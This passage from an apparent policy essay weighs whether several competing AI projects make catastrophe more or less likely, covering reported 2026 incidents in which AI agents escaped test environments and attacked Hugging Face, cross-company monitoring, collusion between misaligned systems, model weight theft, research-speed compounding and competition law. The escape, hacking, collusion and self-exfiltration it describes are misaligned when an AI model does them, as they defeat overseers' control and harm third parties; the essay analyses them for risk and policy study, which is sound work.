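One company's models therefore reacted to the same mistake in three ways. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign that newer models behave better, but warns that the comparison was not controlled. The company also has an interest in that reading. More important for the formula, the separate part of the risk varied between models, even within one project.

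All of these models were running without some of their usual protections. To measure what its models could do, Anthropic had removed the filters and monitoring that it adds to released models. In a separate case that OpenAI disclosed, the UK's AI Security Institute had switched off the filters against hacking to test OpenAI's models and had deliberately given them internet access. Removing protections is a reasonable way to measure a model's abilities, but if every project does it, an error in the test environment is more dangerous for all of them.

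OpenAI itself was running the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July, so no shared supplier was to blame. Its agents found their own way out of the environment, whereas the Claude models used a connection that someone had left open.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November in a case that bears on whether the company's problems are its own. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. The figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. Bonta blames an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes OpenAI's spokesman as replying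 that the suit singles the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". In effect, Bonta alleges a cause specific to OpenAI while the company alleges one that all major labs share, and both have an obvious interest in their own explanation.

Comparing companies' incident counts wouldn't settle whether more projects mean more chances to lose control, because a company that looks harder finds more incidents. Anthropic found its six problem runs only by reviewing 141,006 runs. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

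Together, the incidents fit a mixture of shared and separate causes, so the middle column of the table above is probably closer to the truth than the other two. But they are evidence about failures of containment, and Anthropic found no sign that any of its models was pursuing a goal of its own. How much of the misalignment risk is common to all projects remains a guess.

The incidents also show that one project's failure can help others find their own, and the formula leaves out this benefit of having several projects. Anthropic reviewed its tests because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Within six days it had found its own incidents and notified Irregular, which told the other developers affected before the end of the month. But such a warning helps only if the first failure is small enough to survive.

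### AI systems that watch one another

Supporters of pluralism can also dispute the assumption that one misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe. Other companies' systems, if about as capable, could notice the misaligned one, block its attacks and warn people. Forethought proposed having different companies' AI systems monitor each other, mainly to guard against secret loyalties, but the idea could also apply to misalignment.

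If a single sound system could always restrain the others, a catastrophe would happen only if every project failed. Whether the projects share causes then matters in the opposite way:

| Causes of failure, three projects at 5 percent each | At least one fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Half shared | 9.8% | 2.5% |
| Wholly shared | 5% | 5% |

When projects share causes of failure, it is less likely that at least one fails but more likely that all of them do. So a supporter of pluralism can't argue both that the projects are too alike for an extra one to add much risk and that they are different enough to police one another.

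It is more realistic to assume that two sound systems can sometimes stop a single misaligned one, but that nobody can stop two at once. Three projects are then as safe as one if the sound systems succeed about 68 percent of the time. This figure is almost the same whether the failures are independent or half shared. Three projects have nearly three times as many lone failures as one, so they have to stop about two out of three. The required success rate is 50 percent with two projects and between 83 and 87 percent with five. Adding projects therefore makes the field safer only if the monitoring is very good.

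To be that good, the monitor would have to be about as capable as the system it watches and recognise mistakes it might make itself. Kim and her co-authors found problems with both when they used some models to grade others. Each grader overrated weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one, and underrated stronger models, because it couldn't recognise correct answers to questions it would have got wrong.

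The monitor also needs to see what the other system is doing, and people have to act on its warnings quickly. The California complaint alleges that in September, OpenAI noticed within minutes that an agent had escaped its test environment, but the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in.

#### Collusion between AI systems

The main objection to this kind of checking is that the monitor might also be misaligned and cooperate with the system it monitors. In Cotra's example on Planned Obsolescence, the American and Chinese military systems cooperate, as they do in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* is a story about how events might unfold, so it is not evidence that they will.

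Still, two misaligned systems that want quite different things could both have reason to make a deal, because people might discover either one's goals and retrain it. A deal that gives each of them half of what it wants could be better for both than being retrained, or than fighting each other while people still control the computers they run on.

Such a deal would require both systems to be misaligned at the same time. If each has a 5 percent chance of being misaligned and the failures are independent, both are misaligned 0.25 percent of the time. If half of the risk is shared, this rises to about 2.6 percent, roughly ten times as often. Collusion is therefore a worry mainly if the projects' failures have common causes.

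The two systems would also need to communicate in a way people couldn't read, and each would have to expect the other to keep the deal. A misaligned system might do better by reporting its rival, since people would trust it more and give it more to do. A similar temptation makes cartels unstable. Developers could strengthen the temptation by rewarding systems that expose others and by keeping the monitor's communications open to inspection.

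There is some evidence that AI agents can act together against people's wishes. Hundreds of agents coordinated in the attack on Hugging Face, but they all ran on OpenAI's models. None of the 2026 incidents showed models from different companies cooperating, and the companies had little reason to test for it.

Rendall and his co-authors raise a different worry, which doesn't require a secret deal. They argue that an aligned system might not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones, because systems that don't prioritize gaining power tend to lose influence to those that do. A company might loosen its own system's restrictions to keep up, and so weaken the monitor it was relying on.

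### Stolen models

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. A thief who copies them can run the model without its maker. Forethought asked in a 2024 note whether having several projects makes such theft more likely. More projects mean more security systems, any of which might fail. A single project would also have more money to protect itself and probably better access to the government's security experts.

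The multiplication formula applies to theft too. If each of three projects has a 10 percent chance of having its model stolen, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 27.1 percent. In this example, merging the projects would reduce the danger only if the merged project's chance of theft were below that. But a single project would be a more valuable target. Hadshar and Davidson expect it to attract more serious attacks, and earlier ones, which would leave it less time to prepare. Some vulnerabilities also grow with size, such as the number of employees a spy could bribe, so a very large project might be harder to protect than several small ones. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the overall effect is unclear.

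Hadshar and Davidson think merging projects is more likely to stop dangerous models from spreading widely than to stop China from getting one. Criminals and small states might fail to steal from a single well-defended project. China has the skills and money to keep trying, and it would have a stronger motive if the United States put all its work in one place.

Pluralism also makes the least secure project more attractive to thieves. If one company is two years ahead, a thief who wants the best model has to break into that company. If three companies are a few weeks apart, the thief can choose whichever has the worst security and get something nearly as good. The government could reduce this problem by setting a high security standard for every frontier project or by providing the protection itself. Hadshar and Davidson think companies might accept strict rules because they stand to make so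 much money. But if every project had the same protection, a flaw in it could expose them all at once.

The model itself may even carry out the theft. Rendall and his co-authors cite researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a misaligned system could send copies of itself, with instructions and a promise of help, to foreign governments that have little to lose. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI tightened its controls on model weights after the Hugging Face attack. The California complaint mentions an incident that affected OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

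Stealing a model also adds a project. The stolen copy has whatever hidden flaws the original had, so its goals are no more likely to be misaligned than the original's. But the new owner may remove its safeguards, may not monitor it, and may have no reason to tell anyone when something goes wrong.

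## Whether several projects can stay close to one another

Rivals can restrain a leader only while they keep up with it. Whether the top three American companies stay as close as they are now depends on whether a small lead grows or shrinks once AI does much of the research, and on how many companies can keep paying to develop frontier models.

### Current gaps

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models led the index, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of these leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

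These are changes in the leading model, and the new leader often comes from the same company as the old one. OpenAI's o1-mini and then o1 led for a total of 194 days. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI also led from August 2025 to mid-June 2026, except for 23 days when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes from one company to another since GPT-4.

Many of the leads are too small to mean much. In June, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, while the uncertainty range around each score was more than 10 points wide. Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds tests, so the record of which model led can change. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led for two weeks from 19 February 2026 in one edition of the index but never led in another.

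By 23 October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Google's model from early September had scored only 157, so a company with enough money can catch up quickly. The top score has risen by about 1.3 points a month since GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so Google's three-point gap amounted to a little over two months of progress.

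Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has its own index, which uses a different scale. Around the start of November, Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported that Google led by one point. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then took the lead with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the new GPT-6.2 Astra second, five points above GPT-6 Astra.

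| Date and index | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October, Epoch | 169 | 169 | 166 |
| Start of November, Artificial Analysis | 58 | 57 | 59 |
| 17 November, Artificial Analysis | 65 | about 62 | 60 |

Which project leads also depends on the kind of work. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but only 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. On 26 November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new test of commercially valuable work, though they thought it poor at software engineering. It also seemed intelligent to thezvi, but less useful in practice. In *AI #197*, from early December, he was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5. This is good for pluralism, because a project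 that trails overall may still lead in the field where a customer needs a second opinion.

Other developers are further behind. Meta's best model was nine points behind Google's on the Artificial Analysis index at the start of November. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on Epoch AI's index. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, at six to seven months, which matters for the safeguard because a defender with a downloaded model would face attackers with better ones. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

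### Leads that outsiders cannot see

All of these scores come from models that people outside the company can test. Developers use new models internally first, and Cotra notes on Planned Obsolescence that a company far enough ahead could refuse to sell its best system to anyone, including the government. Suppose two companies have equally good models on sale, but one's internal model is four months ahead of its public one and the other's is one month ahead. The first company would have a three-month lead, but public rankings would show the two as equal.

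In late 2026, OpenAI gave a partial view of its hidden progress when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the perplexity of the company's base models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that the figures improved greatly from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, with a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next model, which OpenAI had not released.

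However, perplexity is a poor measure of the whole lead because it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and not the training that follows. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity despite being nearly three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training. Companies also divide text into units differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and thezvi doubts this but can't rule it out.

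Some careful release policies make it harder to tell which project is ahead. Google offered Gemini 4 Carbon first to people defending against cyberattacks. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to all paying customers, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that only approved organisations get the Mythos version of the same model, which has fewer restrictions. These companies have a good reason to hold dangerous abilities back, but the longer they do so, the less reliably public rankings show who is ahead. Embedded evaluators could tell if every leading project admitted them and they could compare findings.

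### When a head start compounds

Let A be a project's capability, in the sense of how much research its AI systems can do in a month. A simple equation for its growth is

dA/dt = kA^f

The left side is the speed at which A rises. The factor k stands for everything else that speeds up research, mainly computing power, and f measures how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. If f is 0, better AI doesn't speed up research. If f is 1, capability grows at a constant percentage rate. If f is above 1, that rate keeps rising.

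Suppose two projects have the same k and f, neither learns from the other, and one is three months behind. The follower reaches each stage three months after the leader. Its lag in calendar time therefore stays the same whatever the value of f, but its lag in capability can change.

The table gives the leader's capability divided by the follower's. The leader's capability initially grows at a rate of 100 percent a year, a figure chosen for illustration.

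| Months from the start | f = 0.5 | f = 1 | f = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.31 | 1.28 | 1.27 |
| 12 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.56 |
| 18 | 1.16 | 1.28 | 2.25 |
| 21 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 4.0 |
| 23 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 16 |

When f is below 1, the ratio shrinks towards 1 and the head start stops mattering. The ratio stays the same when f equals 1 and grows without limit when f is above 1. With f at 1.5, the equation gives the leader infinite capability after 24 months. Some physical limit would prevent that, but by month 21 the leader already has four times the follower's research capacity, even though the follower is still only three months behind.

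All this assumes both projects have equal computing power. Suppose the leader has more chips, which makes its k 20 percent higher. If f is 0.5, the ratio then settles at 1.44 instead of 1. If f is 1, the ratio grows without limit, though slowly, and is about 1.8 times its starting value after three years. So if f is below 1, a project can make up for a late start but not for a permanent shortage of chips.

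A sudden speed-up has a similar effect, which is easier to see in points on Epoch's index. Suppose the leader automates its research and then progresses ten times as fast, and the follower does the same three months later.

1. At the start, the follower is three months of ordinary progress behind, or about 4 points.
2. During the next three months, the leader makes 30 months of ordinary progress, which is about 39 points at the recent pace. The follower makes 4 points and reaches the place where the leader began.
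3. The follower now speeds up too, but it is 39 points behind and stays there as long as both run at the same speed.

The original GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, 43 points below the best models of October 2026. A three-month lead would thus have grown to roughly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. Nobody would rely on GPT-4 to check GPT-6 Astra for hidden loyalties. Epoch's points may not be comparable across so large a gap, so the example gives only the rough size of the effect.

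### What pulls followers forward

Followers learn from leaders. Researchers publish, change jobs and talk to one another, and rivals can see from a product that something is possible before they know how to do it. A company can also train its model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI strengthened its protections against distillation in GPT-6.2, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, presumably because it thought competitors were gaining from it.

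To add copying to the equation, suppose that it closes a fixed fraction c of the follower's remaining gap each month. If f is 1 or less and the projects have equal computing power, even a little copying lets the follower catch up eventually. If f is above 1, copying at a fixed rate eventually becomes too slow to keep up. In the simplest case, where f is 2, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows whenever the follower's own research raises its capability by more than c a month. For example, a follower that copies 10 percent of the gap each month keeps up only while its own research raises its capability by less than 10 percent a month.

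Copying may also get harder when the follower needs it most. If the leader's AI systems do the research, fewer human employees could take ideas to another company. If the leader also stops selling its best model, rivals can't distil it. The four-month open-weight lag was measured when the leading companies sold most of what they built.

Limits on computing power also restrain the leader. AI researchers need chips both to run on and for their experiments, so a company with ten times as many virtual researchers doesn't get ten times as much done. Suppose a fifth of research time is spent waiting for training runs that nobody can speed up, and AI makes the rest ten times as fast. The work then takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the time it used to, so progress is about 3.6 times as fast. The three-month lead in the example would grow to about 11 months of ordinary progress, or 14 points instead of 39.

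There may also be a ceiling on what software improvements can achieve with a given stock of chips. As the leader nears it, its progress would slow and the follower would close the gap. How much this protects against dominance depends on how long the follower takes to catch up. If the leader reaches the ceiling a year before anyone else, it may have a year in which no other system can counter its own, and it might need only part of that year to make its position permanent.

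### What the evidence says about compounding

Researchers can't observe f directly, so they usually estimate a related number, r, the number of times AI's research ability doubles, on the same chips, each time total research effort doubles. If AI did all the research, its ability would be proportional to total effort raised to the power r, and total effort would build up at a speed proportional to that ability. This gives f = 2 − 1/r, so f is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. The right-hand column of the table above corresponds to r = 2.

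In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated r from the history of several kinds of software. Their estimate was a little below 1 for chess engines and above 1 for some other kinds, with wide margins of error. Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) used a central estimate of about 1.2, with a wide range on both sides of 1. An r of 1.2 makes f about 1.17. With the growth rate in the table, a three-month lead would become a ratio of 1.44 after two years and 3.8 after five. The projects would diverge much more slowly than at f = 1.5, leaving time for copying, new chips or a government to change the outcome.

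These estimates are based on human research during decades when computers were also getting faster, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from research effort and how much from hardware. They also apply to a case where AI does all the research, which is not yet true.

OpenAI's own figures give one measure of how near that is. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates that between March and October the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code for running models at scale. Work where people still have to step in limits the overall speed in the same way as the training runs in the earlier calculation.

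OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. Taken literally, the first answer means that a team with agents and 60 percent of its people does as much as a full team without them, so the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. The answer about computing power gives a multiplier of about 1.4. These are guesses by people who like the tools and did not have to give anything up, but both multipliers are still far below ten.

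OpenAI also concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High level for self-improvement in its safety framework, one level below Critical. It was the first model at that level that the company had released to outsiders, so an internal model may have reached it earlier.

Two other findings fit the view that no self-sustaining loop exists yet. Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, with one attempt each and no human help. Mantell and Stewart report that the models did best on coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results, the parts of research a loop would need most. Epoch repeated the test in November with the two newest leading models, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

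Progress on Epoch's index sped up by about 90 percent in April 2024, but this isn't good evidence that f is above 1. Epoch AI links the change to the rise of reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before they answer) and greater use of reinforcement learning. AI agents could do little research on their own in 2024, so they can hardly have caused the speedup. A one-time speedup from a new method raises k but doesn't change f.

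The evidence may also become less reliable as it becomes more important. METR warns in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If that continues, the first sign of a loop may be that one company's models improve faster than its tests can measure.

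### How many projects the market can pay for

Even if being ahead doesn't help a project get further ahead, the high cost of frontier models could still reduce the number of projects. Companies pay to train a model before they can sell it, and training costs about the same whether the model ends up with a thousand customers or a billion. Industries with costs like these tend to have few companies.

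According to Forethought, two projects can split the revenue from AGI and both cover their costs if total revenue is more than twice the cost of training AGI. In general, the market can support at most R/C equal projects, where R is total revenue and C is what each project has to spend to stay at the frontier. With revenue of $350 billion and a cost of $100 billion each, three projects could survive.

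The rule allows too many projects, because it assumes that total revenue stays the same when another competitor arrives, whereas competition lowers prices. Suppose that each additional project cuts the industry's revenue by a fifth. Two projects would then share $280 billion and earn $140 billion each, but three would share $224 billion and earn about $75 billion each, which is less than their costs. Unequal shares would also make it harder for three projects to survive. Even if total revenue stayed at $350 billion, a project with only 20 percent of it would earn $70 billion and have to drop out or find money elsewhere, while the other two took 50 and 30 percent.

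Prices are under pressure. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, 20 percent less than for its predecessor. Anthropic charges the same for Claude Fable 5.2, which is also cheaper than the model before it. Artificial Analysis found that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra, until recently OpenAI's flagship, at about 15 percent of the cost per task. A company with only the previous generation's best model therefore has little left to sell and must immediately pay for the next one.

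Research is also becoming more expensive as researchers use more AI. At OpenAI's list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth. A thousand researchers each using $23,000 worth a day would use about $5.75 billion worth in a 250-day working year. Running its own models costs OpenAI less than the list price, but a smaller rival that had to rent them would pay the full list price.

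Companies that can't yet cover their costs depend on investors or a rich parent company. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising income. According to Tom's Hardware, Google's releases were irregular for much of 2026 before it regained the lead in November. Meta rebuilt its AI laboratory after its Llama 4 models disappointed. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent. Hindustan Times expected Anthropic to list on the stock market in late November, which would give it another source of money. If investors lost confidence, projects not owned by a technology giant would be the most likely to disappear.

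A project that runs out of money is usually for sale, and the effect on pluralism depends on the buyer. Suppose that five projects have 30, 30, 20, 10 and 10 percent of the industry's computing power, so the effective number of projects is 4.2. If the two smallest merge, that number falls only to 3.8, and the new company may be a stronger rival than either was before. If one of the two largest buys the project with 20 percent, the number falls to 2.8. Competition law can stop a purchase like that, but it can't make a company keep training frontier models at a loss. Forethought counts the legal pressure against monopolies as one reason why the market need not end with a single project.

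Duplicate projects may also last for economic reasons. Forethought points out that markets don't always produce the cheapest arrangement, so two companies may both stay in business even if having only one would waste less money. Competition may also produce enough new ideas to make up for the cost of doing everything twice.

### Shared chips, clouds and owners

Separate projects often depend on the same few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI companies use, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, including Google's. Google and Amazon each own part of Anthropic and rent computing power to it, and Microsoft has long supplied computing power to OpenAI.

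Companies publish little about how much computing power each project uses for research, so this example is invented. Three projects with equal computing power have an effective number of 3. If two of them rent their chips from the same cloud company, the shares by cloud owner are two thirds and one third, and the effective number is 1 / (4/9 + 1/9), or 1.8. If a single manufacturer makes all the chips, the effective number by manufacturer is 1. Which figure matters depends on who might want to interfere. A chief executive plotting to plant secret loyalties controls only his own project, while a government that wanted to stop every project could act through the manufacturer.

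Shared suppliers have so far helped to keep rivals close. When a better chip comes out, several companies can buy it at about the same time, and a project without its own data centres can rent them. An interruption to chip production in Taiwan would reduce everyone's future supply and leave each project with the chips it already had, so their ranking by computing power would stay the same until production resumed.

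Takeoff would change the incentives of a supplier that also competes with its customers. Today, Google gives up computing power for money when it rents chips to Anthropic. If AI systems did the research, the same chips would do the work of thousands of researchers, and Google might earn more by keeping them for its own models than by renting them to a rival. A long contract would protect the customer for a while, but a project that rents most of its computing power could fall behind without making any mistakes.

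### Whether a single project is inevitable

Some people who want to merge Western AI development into one project argue that a merger will happen anyway, so it is better to do it early and design it well. Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought agree that this would be better if a merger were certain, but reject the claim that it is. Another argument for that claim, besides economies of scale, is that governments will take over AGI for national security. Hadshar and Davidson reply that governments could use defence contracts or partnerships with private companies instead. The United States already buys weapons from several competing manufacturers that it doesn't own.

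The other argument is that the leader will gain a decisive strategic advantage when its AI starts to improve itself. Forethought replies that outsiders could prevent this, for instance by overseeing the leader closely or making it share some of its technology with rivals. This addresses the claim that a single project is unavoidable, but it also means the outcome may depend on someone acting in time. If f is well above 1 and followers can't copy fast enough, several projects won't stay close without intervention.

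An optimist might say that no one needs to act, because AI is becoming an ordinary commodity. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economics blogger braddelong discusses a claim that the top model's edge over the pack has shrunk from 26 to 6 percent. If this is right, he argues, the market isn't winner-take-all, and the money will go to companies that build useful products on top of similar models. The short leads on Epoch's index and Google's return in the autumn both support his argument.

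The percentages are less informative than they appear because the zero point of Epoch's index is arbitrary. The October scores of 169 and 166 differ by 1.8 percent. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the difference would be 4.5 percent, even though the models would be just as far apart in ability. Gaps in points or months are safer to compare over time.

The commodity argument also implies low profits, which would let the market support fewer projects. If all frontier models are nearly interchangeable, companies can't charge much more for them than they cost to run, so they can't recover the cost of training. Several companies could remain if they earn enough from other businesses or if investors keep hoping for a larger prize. The industry roughly works this way at present, but neither condition keeps power spread out indefinitely.

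Power probably stays distributed by default as long as humans do most of the research, the leading companies sell nearly everything they build, and new funding keeps coming in. All three conditions held for most of 2024 to 2026, and most of the evidence for close competition comes from that period.

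## Measures that keep several projects in the field

The conditions that have kept the leading American AI companies close to one another may not last, and no law preserves them. People who fear dominance by one project have proposed seven measures that could replace these conditions. Governments have long used two of the measures, merger control and splitting purchases among suppliers, in other industries. They have hardly tried the other five on AI.

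### Merger control and limits on cross-ownership

A competition authority can stop a company from buying a rival, or attach conditions to the purchase. This costs little, because the laws and staff already exist. But the authorities mainly ask whether a deal will hurt customers, and a deal could leave customers no worse off for years while removing one of the three companies able to check the leader.

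The best-known AI cases so far concern suppliers and partners, not mergers between two frontier projects. The US Justice Department is asking how Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face would affect competition, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Officials want to know whether Nvidia would gain control of a basic channel for distributing AI and could use the site against rivals. Hugging Face isn't a frontier project, but many people go there for models they can run without a frontier company's permission. Nvidia says the site will keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds, and it expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027. President Trump has disclosed that he owns Nvidia stock, though NDTV reports no sign that he is involved in the inquiry.

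A buyer can also get most of what it wants without buying the company. In 2025, Nvidia licensed technology from the chip start-up Groq and hired its engineers. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* puts the price at $20 billion and notes that Groq's chief executive moved too. If a larger company similarly licensed a frontier project's models and hired its best few hundred researchers, the project would still exist in name but could no longer train a frontier model. The Justice Department has looked at the Groq deal, so it can examine such arrangements if it notices them.

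Partnerships are harder still to review. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has opened five merger investigations into deals between AI developers and big technology companies since December 2023, according to the law firm Weil. It spent 15 months investigating Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI before deciding in 2025 that it had no jurisdiction. Verdict's *CMA closes investigation into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* quotes the CMA's warning that the decision was not "a finding that no competition concerns arise". The CMA opened its inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral AI on 16 May and closed it the next day, according to the case page, *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024).

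The CMA did not pursue Google's investment in Anthropic because Google could not materially influence Anthropic's commercial policy and Anthropic's British turnover did not exceed £70 million, the East Anglian Daily Times reported. Turnover is a poor guide to the risk of dominance, since a project could be close to a decisive lead while selling very little in Britain. In January 2026, the British government proposed narrowing the tests that give the CMA jurisdiction (Osborne Clarke, 2026). The law firm Macfarlanes thinks the CMA would still have had grounds for its AI inquiries under the proposed rules.

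The European Union now has the strongest legal basis for acting early. On 9 September 2026, its General Court upheld the European Commission's decision to stop Booking, which has 60 to 70 percent of online hotel agency sales, from buying the flight agency eTraveli, although the two companies hardly competed. The court accepted that a deal that "consolidates and perpetuates" already weak competition can be unlawful even if it doesn't make competition measurably worse, according to Mondaq's *Booking/Etraveli*. National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026) adds that the purchase would have raised Booking's share by less than 1 percent. By the same reasoning, the Commission might stop a dominant AI company from buying a tiny one with a promising training method. But the precedent requires a company that is already dominant, so it helps least while the leading AI companies are evenly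 matched.

The European Commission's draft merger guidelines, due for completion by the end of 2026 according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*, are more favorable to deals that give companies useful scale. This could also help keep several projects in the field, if two small ones merge into one that can compete with the leaders.

Cross-ownership warrants milder treatment. Google owns about 13.7 percent of Anthropic, so if Google wins $100 of profit from Anthropic, it loses $13.70 through its stake and still has an $86.30 incentive to compete. With a 50 percent stake, the incentive would be only $50. Banning such stakes would deprive Anthropic of two of its biggest backers and might leave the field with one project fewer. A better rule would limit investors' votes, board seats and access to confidential plans.

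A recent American order in the gun industry could be a model for limiting an investor's control over a rival. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) describes a Federal Trade Commission order that lets Beretta's parent company invest in the gunmaker Sturm, Ruger but bars it from putting non-independent directors on the board. Regulators could check compliance with a similar order for AI companies by examining share registers and board minutes. They would find it harder to detect influence through contracts, such as a cloud company privately threatening not to renew a rival's chip supply.

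### Buying from several suppliers

A government that divides its AI purchases among several projects gives the weaker ones income they might not get on the open market. But its staff then have to learn several systems, its engineers have to connect and secure each one, and some units get a product that isn't the best available.

The US Air Force accepted costs like these in the 1980s, when it split its orders for F-16 engines between Pratt & Whitney and General Electric. After the Defense Department dropped Anthropic in 2026, it still needed Claude for up to six more months, which shows that a second contract does not guarantee a working backup.

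An agency could also easily satisfy a purchasing rule while still depending on one developer. It could place 95 percent of its orders with that developer and token orders with two others, which gives an effective number of suppliers of about 1.1. Or it could buy from four contractors that all build on the same model. To enforce the rule, someone outside the purchasing office would need a register of which model runs in which product, including subcontractors' products. Drills, such as running a logistics command for a week on its second supplier's AI, would show whether it still depends on the first.

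Forethought's report on coups also recommends using purchase contracts to require developers to audit their models for secret loyalties and share information about what the models can do. A buyer can insist on such terms more easily when several developers are bidding.

Purchases alone probably can't keep a failing project running. In the earlier example with $350 billion of revenue, a project with a fifth of the market fell $30 billion short of its yearly costs. To close that gap, a military customer would have to spend an extra $30 billion with it every year.

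### A duty to sell what a developer uses itself

Cotra proposes on Planned Obsolescence requiring AI companies to let anyone buy any model they use internally. A legislature would have to impose this requirement, and she notes that a third party would have to verify compliance. The requirement would address leads that public rankings can't show, because no company could spend six months using a system that nobody else could test, buy or defend against.

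The harm from this duty depends on what a developer does with a model that is too dangerous to sell. It might sell the model anyway, which would give criminals a strong hacking tool, or stop using the model until safeguards were ready, which would also slow the leader's own research. Anthropic reportedly holds back general releases of new frontier models now. Under Cotra's rule, it could do so only if it also stopped using them.

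Restricting sales to approved buyers would reduce the danger. Auditors, rival developers, hospitals and the armed forces could have the full model while the public got one with stricter filters. An outside body would have to choose the buyers, because the developer could leave out those who might expose it.

A developer could evade the duty in many ways. It could set an absurd price, answer outsiders slowly or silently give them worse answers, as an Anthropic policy allowed before the company reversed it. It could also call a model an experiment and claim not to be "using" it. Even an honest seller might run a million copies for its own research and have capacity for only a few thousand for customers. An inspector would therefore need records of what runs in the company's data centres and a way to confirm that the model on sale is the same file as the one used internally. Embedded evaluators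 such as METR's researchers at Anthropic would be well placed to make these checks.

Nobody has imposed such a duty on a frontier project. The closest parallel is European competition law on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one company's software use another's. Under guidelines from September 2026, a dominant company may break the law by restricting an API it developed for outsiders, even if rivals could manage without it, according to Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026). In June, the European Commission had already ordered Meta to temporarily restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp.

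This law would apply too late to keep several projects in the field, because the guidelines treat dominance as unlikely below a 40 percent market share, and three equal projects would each have 33 percent. The rule may also not cover a model that a company built only for its own use.

### Cheap access and the sale of older weights

Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought suggest two duties that would apply only to the leading project. It would have to offer cheap API access to models close to its best, so that it could not keep its abilities to itself or charge monopoly prices. It would also have to sell other AGI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one.

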